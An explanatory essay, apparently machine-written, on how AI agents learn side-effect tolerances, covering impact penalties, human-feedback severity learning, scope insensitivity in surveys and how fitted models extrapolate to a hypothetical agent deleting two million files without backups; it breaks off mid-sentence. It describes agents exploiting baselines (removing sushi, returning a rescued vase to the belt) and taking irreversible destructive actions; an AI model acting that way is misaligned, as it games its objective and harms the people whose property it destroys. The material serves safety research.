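# Learned side-effect tolerances and novel, large or irreversible effects

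## What is a learned disturbance tolerance?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by acting on the world, for example by steering a robot or issuing commands on a computer. Its actions nearly always change more than the task requires, and these extra changes are called side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if the direct route is even slightly quicker. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and no one can list every such mishap beforehand.

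On the podcast AXRP, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact that the agent does not need in order to achieve its objective. By this definition, breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot can walk round it, but breaking eggs to cook an omelette is not.

An agent's disturbance tolerance is the amount or kind of side effect it treats as acceptable. Every useful agent changes the world in some way, so someone has to decide how much incidental change to allow. A designer can set the tolerance by hand, or the agent can learn it from routine judgments, which are the approvals, refusals, corrections and demonstrations that people give in everyday, low-stakes use. Learning spares the designer the impossible task of listing every acceptable side effect, but the tolerance then depends on the cases people happened to judge, which are mostly small and easy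 to undo.

### The penalty and its parts

Most proposals for limiting side effects share one form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use to compare them:

reward = task reward − λ · d(state, baseline)

The task reward is the reward the designer specified for doing the job. The baseline is a reference state of the world, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d quantifies how far the actual state has moved from that baseline. The weight λ (lambda) converts deviation into lost reward, so it determines how much task reward is needed to justify one unit of disturbance.

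Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box, loses 1 point by walking round the vase, and a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1. When λ is 2, breaking the vase leaves 8 points and the detour leaves 9, so the robot takes the detour. When λ is 0.5, breaking the vase leaves 9.5 points, so the robot breaks it. The robot still makes the omelette when λ is 2, because the penalty for three broken eggs is 6 points and the reward is 10, which leaves 4 points, compared with zero for not cooking. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, rely on this balance to separate intended effects from side effects without specifying either in advance.

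The choice of baseline affects the agent's incentives. The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but every later change then counts as a deviation, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the diner can eat it. The inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, removes that incentive because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can give an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, since the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

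*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized once for each action and gains nothing by reversing its own success. The comparison has to simulate both branches into the future. Otherwise, the agent would escape the penalty for setting a vase on the belt now if the vase broke two steps later, because the baseline would by then include the broken vase. Lindner and colleagues regard some problems with this version as still open. Doing nothing is not a safe reference point for an agent driving a car on a motorway. An agent should also undo some effects of its actions. For example, if it opens the front door to go shopping, it ought to close the door again before the wind knocks over the vase inside.

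The deviation measure brings in two properties of effects that matter for everything that follows. Magnitude is how much an effect changes, for instance the number of files, people or systems that it touches. A measure can miss it altogether. If d only records whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, any irreversible act takes the maximum value, and as Krakovna and colleagues point out, breaking a hundred vases then costs no more than breaking one. (Relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all states, and attainable utility preservation, which tracks the agent's ability to pursue other goals, both avoid this defect.)

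An irreversible effect is a change that cannot be undone with acceptable effort or expense. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, classes a broken vase as irreversible but marks on a wall as reversible, because somebody can repaint the wall even if the robot cannot. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. In a test environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent must push a box out of its way. A box pushed into a corner stays there permanently, while a box against a wall loses only some of its freedom to move, as Krakovna described on AXRP. People disagree about which changes should count. An agent may irreversibly alter the weather just by moving around, but people would object only if the result were something harmful, such as a hurricane.

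### Where the tolerance sits

In the formula, a tolerance is most visible in the weight λ. When λ is low, the agent accepts a lot of disturbance for a little reward. Designers often find the value by trial, starting high and lowering it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be narrow, so a fixed step size may skip from a λ at which the agent does nothing to one at which it behaves unsafely.

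Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the trial with a running adjustment for language-model agents. Several overseers score each candidate action, and the penalty adds up how far those scores differ from the scores of a cautious default such as deferring. After each action the weight changes by the rule

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 for what went wrong, α is the rate of loss that the user will accept, and η is a step size. Losses raise the weight and harmless actions lower it. With α at 5%, nineteen harmless actions cancel the increase from one full loss. The method keeps the long-run average loss near its target, and on code-editing tasks and text games the measured violation rates came close to the targets. An average is what it controls, though, and no single loss can count for more than 1.

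A tolerance can instead be a threshold or budget on d. Amodei and colleagues earlier suggested giving the agent a limited budget of impact. *CASEL* (2026) fits such a threshold for agents that use software tools. Each proposed action gets a score, and the agent executes it directly if the score is at or below a cut-off. The procedure looks for the cut-off that allows the most actions while keeping their average harm under a chosen limit. Because it estimates that average from a finite sample, it adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of calibration examples below the cut-off and δ is the accepted chance of error. For 2,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the margin for one fixed cut-off is about 2.7 percentage points. The inequality applies to actions drawn in the same way as the calibration examples.

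Weights and thresholds are closely related. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can be read as the multiplier of an implied constraint, that is, the weight at which the best penalised behaviour is also the best behaviour under a limit. They still differ in use, since a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty at a given weight, while a hard threshold applies however large the reward is.

The third place learning can enter is the measure of badness. Instead of using a formula for d, the agent learns a severity score that rates a dirty rug as less severe than an injured pedestrian. Amodei and colleagues proposed learning such a penalty across many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Some methods infer what people care about from how they keep their surroundings, but asking them is more direct.

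### Learning severity from human feedback

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) developed this approach in full in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. Their agent has a model of its surroundings that is good enough for its task but contains nothing about side effects. In one example, the agent has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible, and its model doesn't include the fact that pushing the box across a rug dirties the rug.

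The first step is to collect labels. The paper compares several formats for doing this, and in most of them each label applies to a single action in a single state.

- With random queries, the person states the exact penalty for an action that the agent picked at random. This is the ideal case, and the authors concede that people can seldom supply such numbers.
- With approval, the person only allows or refuses. A strict judge refuses every action that has a side effect, a lenient judge refuses only the severe ones.
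- With corrections, the person watches the agent work, stops it at an unacceptable action and supplies a better one. The agent then treats every other action in that state as unacceptable.
- With demonstrations, the person performs the whole task, and the agent marks each point at which its own plan would have differed.

Only the first format has graded penalties. In the others, an acceptable action gets a penalty of zero and an unacceptable one gets a fixed penalty, which in the experiments is the largest penalty in the problem. Under strict approval, a splash and a serious soaking therefore get the same penalty.

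The second step fits a model to these labels so that it can score actions nobody judged. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Cross-validation selects its settings by measuring the error on labels held out from the fitting. In the box task, the model's input features are whether the agent is pushing the box and what surface it is on. In a second task, a simulated drive past puddles, they are the car's speed, whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is nearby.

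The third part is the planner, which ranks the task reward above the side-effect penalty instead of adding the two together as the penalty formula does. It computes the best achievable task performance, keeps only the plans that fall short of that optimum by no more than a permitted loss, called the slack, and picks the one with the lowest learned penalty. An algorithm in the paper finds the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. It solves the task, solves it again with every action that has a side effect forbidden, and takes the difference. If the quickest route takes 20 steps and the quickest route that avoids the rug takes 23, the slack is 3 (leaving aside the discounting of later steps). If there is no route without side effects, the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to choose the slack.

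Because of this ranking, the learned penalty chooses only among plans that already satisfy the task requirement and does not change the requirement itself. The agent gives up no more task performance than the slack permits, whether the forest scores an action at 10 or at ten million. The arrangement therefore contains two tolerances, one in the severity score and one in the slack, and a correct severity score cannot make up for a slack that is too small.

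The experiments used grids of 15 by 15 cells, with five instances of each task and results averaged over 100 trials. Severe effects carried a penalty of 10 and mild ones 5. Feedback came from an oracle, a source of answers that represents the person. Where side effects were avoidable, corrections needed the fewest samples, and random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it carries no information about mild effects. More demonstrations did not always help, since they leave the agent ignorant of states the demonstrator never visited, but they were still better than no learning. When side effects were unavoidable in the box task and the slack was 15% of the expected task cost, strict approval became less effective because the agent had to choose the lesser harm without labels that distinguished mild effects from severe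 ones.

The experiments also tested the weighted-penalty approach as a rival, with a deviation measure built on the severity model learned from random queries. It did poorly regardless of the number of queries. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better, sometimes nearly as well as the ideal agent. The rival had to be modified to run in this setting, so its results against the other planner are weak evidence about which is better. The gap between its results with the learned model and with the perfect one is more informative, because only the quality of the severity information changed.

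A further experiment removed the features that predict harm, which were the surface type in the box task and the puddles and pedestrians in the driving task. Every kind of feedback became less useful, because identical descriptions now came with conflicting labels. Effects that build up over a sequence of actions cause a related difficulty, because the method needs a penalty that can be divided among single steps. For example, deleting either a file or its backup does little harm while the other exists, but deleting both loses the data. An agent whose description of the world omits backups can't attribute that loss to any single step.

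All this is good evidence that an agent can learn a tolerance from ordinary feedback, but it is at best indirect evidence about unprecedented effects. The forest had to generalise to new cells, but their surfaces were familiar, and the test penalties were the same 5 and 10 as in the labels. The agent could not undo dirtying the rug or splashing the pedestrian, but these effects were small.

Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are "undesirable, but not catastrophic or prohibitive", that appear immediately, and that leave the agent able to finish its task. They write that the ranking may have to change for safety-critical effects, so that avoiding harm takes priority over the task. In their 2020 survey, they call the approach unsuitable for safety-critical consequences because the task comes first. They reason that developers generally design and test systems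 against catastrophic failures before deployment, which leaves the more frequent, moderate harms for the system to learn to avoid. This split suits a robot vacuum cleaner, whose worst accidents an engineer can mostly anticipate, but it suits an agent with broad access to a computer system less well, because the same command can be trivial or ruinous depending on its target.

Later work in the same line makes feedback easier to collect but keeps the same severity scale. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the agent choose when to ask and in which format, and they add rankings, gaze data and refusals with a severity rating. For example, breaking a vase on a carpet counts as mild and breaking it on a hard floor as severe. A random forest again extends the labels to new states, this time by sorting actions into three classes with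 penalties of 0, 5 and 10, so no side effect in these experiments is rated worse than severe.

### The storage agent

Krakovna and colleagues mention a software counterpart of the vase, in which an agent removing a computer virus should not delete files needlessly. In a similar invented case, a company runs an agent that tidies its storage by deleting files that nobody seems to need. Reviewers have judged 2,000 of its proposed deletions, which ranged from 1 to 1,000 files and always had a backup. They allowed 1,940 (97%) and refused 60. The agent has learned its tolerance from these verdicts, and that tolerance could be a weight, a threshold or a severity score. After a change in its permissions, the agent can now delete 2,000,000 files together with their backups.

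In the formula, the task reward is the space the agent frees, a natural baseline is the storage as it would be if the agent had never run, and a simple deviation measure is the number of files missing. The new deletion is 2,000 times the size of the largest one anyone judged and, unlike all the judged deletions, it is irreversible.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that learned its strategies in an office and then has to work on a factory floor, where those strategies may be dangerous. They worry most about bad decisions that are silent as well as unpredictable. For the storage agent, a silent failure would be a wrong verdict on the two million files despite good scores on held-out verdicts and high stated confidence, with no later feedback to reveal the mistake.

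The company could also add a rule that does not depend on the 2,000 verdicts, such as a ban on deleting the last copy of a file. This kind of rule is a fixed limit, or backstop. It governs irreversible or very large effects, it is not derived from routine judgments, and the learned tolerance cannot override it. Krakovna and colleagues accept that such constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but object that they are too rigid as a general guard against side effects. A ban on making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette at any reward. The ban on deleting last copies would also make the agent keep every worthless file that the company has only one copy of.

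## What can routine judgments reveal about large or permanent effects?

Whether the company needs such a ban depends partly on how much the agent can learn from the 2,000 verdicts it already has. Each verdict rules out some tolerances, so we can find this out without an experiment by checking which ones remain.

### What a verdict rules out

In the simplest case, the reviewers share a single limit and allow every deletion up to that size. If they allow a deletion of 300 files, the limit is at least 300. If they refuse one of 800, it is below 800, and verdicts on sizes in between would narrow the range. But if they allowed every deletion they saw, the largest of which was 1,000 files, the limit could be 1,500 or three million, and both values would fit the verdicts equally well. A Bayesian learner, which gives each possible limit a probability and revises it as evidence comes in, would finish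 with the same odds between those two values as it started with. Its estimate of whether the reviewers would allow deleting the two million files would come entirely from its starting assumptions.

The 60 refusals may not help establish an upper limit on size, because reviewers can refuse a deletion for unrelated reasons. If they refused the deletion of 40 contracts but allowed the deletion of 1,000 old log files, no single size limit fits both decisions, and they presumably refused the first because the files were contracts. Approvals are also imperfect evidence, since a reviewer in a hurry may allow a deletion without noticing how large it is.

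If the tolerance is a weight instead of a threshold, small cases seem to reveal more. Suppose a deletion frees 10 gigabytes and removes 500 files. Reviewers who allow it value each lost file at no more than 10/500, or 0.02, gigabytes of freed space, and reviewers who refuse it value each file at more. With enough verdicts, the agent can estimate the weight λ closely and multiply it by two million to weigh the loss of two million files. But the multiplication assumes that the two-millionth file matters exactly as much as the first, and no judged case tests this.

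Permanence is harder still. Suppose the agent's penalty has one term for missing files and another for files that no longer exist anywhere:

penalty = w₁ · (files missing) + w₂ · (files with no remaining copy)

Every judged deletion had a backup, so the second count was zero in all 2,000 cases and w₂ dropped out of the sum. The formula predicts the same verdicts and gets the same score on held-out data whether w₂ is zero or a million. Statisticians call such a weight unidentified, and another two million verdicts on backed-up deletions would not help estimate it.

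The fitting software will still produce some value. Many standard methods shrink every weight towards zero unless the data support another value, and here they would return exactly zero. The agent would then treat a permanent deletion like one with a backup. The random forest that Saisubramanian and colleagues used would do no better, because a decision tree can only split cases on a feature that varies among them.

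The company could ask its reviewers to rule on a few small deletions without backups, which would at least let it estimate w₂. But the formula would then treat losing two million last copies as two million times as bad as losing one. A company that can easily absorb the loss of one file may go bankrupt if it loses all of them, and only verdicts on large permanent losses could reveal how much worse that is.

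### What a clean record shows

The company might prefer to look at outcomes. If none of the 2,000 cases ended in disaster, the rule of three converts that record into an upper bound on the disaster rate. Let p be the chance of disaster in each case, and assume the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no disaster in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, which is very nearly 3/n. For 2,000 cases the bound is 0.15%, or about one in 667, and any higher rate would have produced at least one disaster with a probability above 95%. (The reviewers blocked 60 of the deletions, so strictly the record covers 1,940 cases, but the bound barely changes.)

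An agent that makes 1,000 deletions a day could cause three disasters every two days without exceeding that 0.15% bound, and the company would need three million clean cases to lower the bound to one in a million. The bound also doesn't limit how much each disaster destroys. If each disaster destroys two million files, a rate of 0.15% means an expected loss of 3,000 files per deletion, three times the size of the largest deletion anyone judged.

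Most importantly, the bound holds only for cases of the same kind. The company has seen no deletions without a backup, so for those n is zero, and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is. The record is therefore compatible with any disaster rate for such deletions, up to 100%. The backups may also explain why the record is clean, since the reviewers could have wrongly approved dozens of deletions and someone could have restored the files each time.

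### Reading preferences from the state of the world

People also reveal what they care about in how they keep their surroundings, without anyone having to judge an agent's actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have usually lived or worked in a place for some time before a robot arrives. Suppose Alice has never mentioned the vase in a room she has crossed ten times, and half of the equally quick routes go straight through it. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance of it still standing would be (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. If she did care, it would almost certainly be standing, which makes an intact vase about a thousand times more likely than if she didn't.

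Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, generalises this calculation. It describes each state of the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. It also assumes that she acts almost at random when her options are nearly equal in value and almost always picks the best one when the difference is large. For any set of weights, the algorithm can then compute how likely Alice was to leave the room as the robot finds it:

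P(present state | weights) = sum of P(past | weights) over every past that ends in the present state

Each past is a sequence of T steps. The algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise this probability, allowing for a prior over the weights. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and the reward for its own task.

Shah and colleagues compared this with two impact penalties in small grid worlds, one on any change in the features and one based on relative reachability. All three methods avoided a vase on the shortest route. When a toy train was also running round the room, the agent penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. In another room the train needed a new battery, which the task reward didn't include. Both impact penalties counted using up the battery as a side effect, so those agents let the train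 stop. The new algorithm inferred from the running train and one missing battery that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and its agent delivered the battery.

The algorithm failed in a room where the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly on the robot's route. The vase would have been intact whether or not Alice cared about it, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero and the robot walked through the vase. With either impact penalty, the robot avoided it. The storage agent has the same problem with w₂.

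In a further test, the researchers did not tell the algorithm where Alice had started, so it had to consider every possible starting point. From some of them, her quickest route would have gone through the vase. With those starting points included, the robot avoided the vase. So Alice need not have come near the vase, as long as the algorithm includes the possibility that she did.

The algorithm also needs a value for T, the length of time Alice has been acting. If T is too short, the algorithm learns little about her, and the robot's behaviour moves closer to what the task reward alone would produce. Shah and colleagues describe this as degrading gracefully, since the robot does no worse than it would without the method. But the task reward alone leads the robot to break the vase, so an agent that finds no evidence about a side effect assigns it no penalty.

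The approach does have one advantage over routine verdicts, in that it can protect things nobody has ever asked about. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of walking into a room with an elaborate house of cards. A visitor who has never seen such a thing still takes care not to knock it down, because someone obviously built it and nobody would go to that much trouble without caring about the result.

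The storage agent could reason the same way about a collection of hand-labelled photographs. It could even learn something about w₂, because a company that pays to keep second copies of its files presumably minds losing them.

It is uncertain how well this would work outside a grid world. The 2019 algorithm needs an exact model of the environment's behavior and a handwritten list of features, and it has to consider every possible past. Lindner and Shah describe a successor, Deep RLSP, that samples likely pasts instead. One learned model predicts which action led to the present state, another predicts the state before that action, and the algorithm alternates between them to simulate backward step by step.

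Deep RLSP taught a robot in a physics simulator to move forward from a single snapshot of another policy doing so, although not as well as training on the true reward would have. It also roughly learned a balancing trick, though the robot's head sometimes touched the ground. These experiments tested imitation, and the "human" and the robot had the same body. They are indirect evidence about large or permanent side effects, since Lindner and Shah mention learning constraints, such as not breaking a vase, as a promising use for later work.

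Things that survive without anyone's effort are a more basic problem. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People want the atmosphere to contain it, but their algorithm would not infer this preference, because the atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of what people do. The algorithm could even wrongly infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, because they have spent two centuries adding it. Shah and colleagues think this limit has little relevance to household robots but may matter for more capable systems. I think that is right, because many of the largest possible effects are ones that nobody has yet been able to cause, so their absence reveals little about what people want.

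The storage agent can face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the company holds the only recording of an earthquake, made automatically by a sensor and never opened. The file has no labels and no second copy, so it looks like rubbish, but no one can record that earthquake again.

### Asking about extreme cases

The company could also ask its reviewers directly whether the agent may delete two million files along with their backups. Asking puts no files at risk, and a single refusal would establish the upper limit that 1,940 approvals could not. Direct questions can therefore solve the identification problem for any case that someone thinks to ask about. But people's answers about extreme cases may not properly reflect how large or permanent the effects are.

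Economists have studied this for decades because they sometimes need to put a price on environmental damage. One method, contingent valuation, is to ask people how much they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon hired a team to test whether such surveys give valid answers. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two Georgia malls how much their household would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets to keep migrating birds out of waste-oil ponds. Each of the 1,205 people who completed the questionnaire read one of three versions, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

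After the team had removed unusable answers, the results were:

| Birds saved | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The mean payment was only $8, or 10%, higher for saving a hundred times as many birds, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Individual answers varied so much that the standard error of the $8 difference was about $15, so the survey could have missed a modest increase, but it would very probably have detected a doubling. Economists call this weak response to quantity "scope insensitivity".

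If reviewers scored lost files in this way, an agent that learned from them could make terrible choices. They might give a penalty of 10 for losing 2,000 files and 11 for losing 200,000, the same ratio as the mean payments. An agent that adds up penalties would then rather lose 200,000 files once than 2,000 files twice.

One possible explanation is that people answered an easier question. In early focus groups, Desvousges and colleagues found that many participants were estimating what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The team added wording to prevent this, but it may not have fully worked. People who still estimated the cost would have had little reason to give a higher figure for more birds, since the price of a net doesn't depend on how many it saves.

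Exxon also had an obvious interest in discrediting the surveys that others might use to calculate its damages. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in a foreword to the second edition that Exxon put no pressure on the researchers. He also mentions earlier tests that compared hypothetical answers with real payments. For strawberries there was no significant difference, and for deer-hunting permits the answers were off by 25%, 33% and 0% in three experiments. Boyle points out that people had experience of paying in these situations, so the tests provide little evidence about the accuracy of answers where people have no such experience. Reviewers likewise have no experience of approving the loss of two million files.

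Defenders of contingent valuation accept that surveys sometimes produce answers that are insensitive to scope, but they maintain that well-designed surveys find sensitivity. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* reports more than 30 tests with independent samples, in response to critics who had claimed that hardly any existed beyond those by Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

The disagreement continues. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in Arctic Norway. Their baseline results were ambiguous about whether the amount people would pay depended on the size of the spill. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges and two co-authors about how to analyse a later survey. It seems safest to conclude that people can respond to magnitude,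 but that a company shouldn't assume its own questions will make them do so.

Permanence raises a separate difficulty. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and a catastrophe that kills everyone. He thought the last two differed more than the first two, because extinction also destroys the future. As Schubert (2018) explained in a talk, Parfit expected most people to disagree and to see the larger difference between peace and near-extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which people could recover.

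More people found extinction uniquely bad when Schubert and colleagues asked about an animal species instead of humans. Participants also found human extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, which are nearly the same in both catastrophes, and pay less attention to the long-term consequences.

The participants may not have been making a mistake. Valuing 200,000 birds no more than 2,000 is hard to defend, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a coherent reason to see little difference between extinction and near-extinction. Even so, such answers pose a practical problem for an agent that learns from them, because the weight it gives to permanence would depend on how somebody phrased the question.

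These weaknesses matter less when the agent only needs a yes or no. Reviewers who can't say how much worse it is to lose 20 million files than two million will probably refuse both. But an agent that has to trade a permanent loss against task reward, or choose between two losses, needs to know how bad each loss is.

### Choosing what to ask, and asking why

Somebody still has to think of asking about backups. The method of Anand and Saisubramanian may help, because the agent picks its own questions. It groups all the states it might encounter by similar features. At first it divides its questions equally among the groups, then it asks more in the groups where people's answers differed most from its model's predictions. It measures this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are. It always asks about at least one state in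 every group. To choose a format, it considers how likely the person is to answer, how much effort an answer takes and what it learned from earlier answers in that format.

Requiring at least one question per group could help the storage agent. If the agent sorts possible deletions by whether a backup exists, it has to ask about a deletion without one in the first round, even if none has come up in everyday use. But the agent can only form groups from features it already has. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot crosses a city where the ground is concrete, grass or grass with puddles, so there can be at most three groups. If the storage agent has no feature for backups, it will never ask about them. It also assumes at first that every action is safe, so it treats a permanent deletion as harmless until someone corrects it.

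In four simulated tasks, the method avoided side effects about as well as competing methods or better. Avoiding them raised the cost of reaching the goal, which in the city task averaged 49.2, compared with 36.1 for an agent that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one with full knowledge of them. The researchers simulated the human feedback and assumed in their model that answers are immediate and accurate, an assumption the bird survey gives some reason to doubt.

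Asking people for their reasons is another way to get more out of each answer. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, did this with a car-racing game. They first trained a simulator on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in the simulator for about five minutes, deliberately going off the road now and then. Afterwards, the person compared pairs of short clips and said whether each clip was safe. If both were safe, they also said which one they preferred.

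The reward model learns from a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of clips. The number is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first, and 0.5 for a tie. In the standard formula for learning from preferences, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in total reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference corresponds to a target of 1, so the difference keeps growing until training stops. Safety therefore takes priority over speed, but the person never specifies by how much.

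Answers with reasons took 7.9 seconds each on average, compared with 7.1 seconds for a preference alone, so 500 answers took about 66 minutes instead of 59. Over ten test drives, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the two cars trained on preferences alone, but it scored lower than one of them, partly because it slowed down for bends.

The method depends heavily on the answers that concern safety. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car still kept almost entirely off the grass. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method still worked with an error rate of up to 10% but failed above 15%. The car also didn't learn from the reasons what was wrong with driving on grass. It did well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse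 when they changed both, probably because it had learned to stay on grey and avoid green.

The basic version of the method collects no information about how large an effect is. If both clips are unsafe, the pair counts as a tie, even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a car that has spun off the track. An extended version distinguishes grass, potholes and collisions with other cars, but the designer decides how to rank them.

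Kazantzidis and colleagues also discuss dangers too serious to record. They suggest collecting controlled failures, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Where a car could drive off a cliff, they would label the area near the edge as unsafe, which can work because the car has to cross that area before it falls. Deletion has no comparable area to label, since the command that removes a spare copy can be identical to the one that removes the last copy. The company could run the agent on a duplicate of its storage system and have the reviewers inspect the damage, but they would still have to judge how bad it would have been to lose the real files.

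## What does a fitted tolerance do beyond the range of its data?

The storage agent must judge the deletion of the two million files, but the 2,000 judgments are compatible with almost any answer. Its verdict therefore depends on the type of model the company fitted. Models can give completely different verdicts on this deletion even if they agree closely about routine ones.

### Extending the curve

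Suppose the reviewers refused 1% of the deletions of a single file and 5% of the deletions of 1,000 files. A common way to model such rates is logistic regression, which assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · x

where p is the probability of refusal and x measures the size of the deletion. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. It is −4.60 when p is 1% and −2.94 when p is 5%, so these two rates determine a and b as soon as someone has decided what x should be.

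If x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of files, it runs from 0 to 3 over the judged range, and the log-odds rise by 0.55 with every tenfold increase. For two million files, x is 6.3 and the log-odds are −1.13, so the refusal probability is 24% and an agent with a cut-off of 50% deletes the files. If x is the number of files itself, the log-odds rise by 0.00165 per file, or about 3,300 over two million files. The refusal probability is then effectively 100%, and the agent does not delete the files.

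A decision tree sorts the judged cases into groups and predicts the refusal rate of each group, rather than extending a curve. Its top group might contain every deletion of more than 900 files, with a refusal rate of about 5%. A deletion of two million files also falls in that group, so the tree predicts 5% and the agent deletes the files. A random forest also predicts close to 5%.

| Model | Refusal at 300 files | Refusal at 2,000,000 files | Smallest deletion refused |
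|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, logarithm of the count | 3.8% | 24% | 225 million files |
| Logistic, tenth root of the count | 3.5% | 69% | 580,000 files |
| Logistic, raw count | 1.6% | 100% | 2,800 files |
| Decision tree | depends on the groups | about 5% | none |

The verdicts might show whether the logarithm or the raw count fits better, since the two curves predict noticeably different refusal rates at 300 files. They are much less likely to separate the logarithm from the tenth root, although those two curves lead to opposite decisions on whether to allow the two million deletions. Within the judged range, the logarithm and tenth-root curves never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, and telling them apart would take well over 10,000 verdicts, even if every one concerned a deletion of the most informative size.

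A lower cut-off helps only in some cases. With a cut-off of 20%, the agent would also refuse under the logarithmic curve. Under the decision tree, the cut-off would have to be below 5% for the agent to refuse, and it would then also refuse the deletions of 1,000 files that reviewers nearly always allow.

*Binary Outcome Models with Extreme Covariates* (2025) offers some evidence about which form works better at the extremes. It compares predictions of yes-or-no outcomes for cases with extreme inputs, scoring each model by the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes. In one comparison, a model of the extreme cases that used the logarithm of the input scored about −1,434. An ordinary logistic model scored 179 points worse when fitted to all the data, but only 19 points worse when fitted to the extreme cases alone. Most of the gap therefore came from fitting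 the curve to ordinary cases. The company can't fit its curve to extreme cases because it has no verdicts on extreme deletions. If it only switched to using the logarithm, it would get the curve that lets the agent delete the files.

### Deviation measures with a ceiling

The choice of curve makes no difference if the deviation measure discards the size of the effect. Suppose the company divides the number of files by 1,000, the largest number it has seen, and caps the result at 1. Deleting 1,000 files and deleting two million then both have a deviation of 1, so all the curves above give 5% for both.

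Changing the weight λ doesn't help either. A weight high enough to stop the agent deleting two million files for a given reward would also stop it deleting 1,000 files for the same reward. The cap can even encourage more damage. If the measure counts all files missing since the agent started, an agent that has already deleted 1,000 incurs no further penalty for deleting the rest.

A smooth measure can have nearly the same defect. If n is the number of files deleted, n/(n + 1,000) never reaches 1, but it is 0.9995 for two million files and 0.99995 for 20 million. Deleting ten times as many files adds less than 0.0005 to the deviation.

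Designers have a good reason for using caps, however. Hoeffding's inequality requires a known upper limit on the harm from each action, and the margin of 2.7 percentage points for 2,000 examples was for a limit of 1. The margin grows in proportion to the limit, so if an action can destroy up to two million files, the company could guarantee only that the average loss per action was at most about 55,000 files above its estimate, even though no judged deletion exceeded 1,000. A cap reduces this margin, but the guarantee then excludes any harm above the cap.

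### Falling back on the average

Neural networks are harder to analyse than these curves because nobody chooses their form explicitly. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a constant value, close to the best prediction possible without using the input. Researchers had long thought that predictions on unfamiliar inputs were erratic and overconfident.

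They call this value the optimal constant solution. For training labels y₁ to y_N and a loss function L, it is the constant c that minimises

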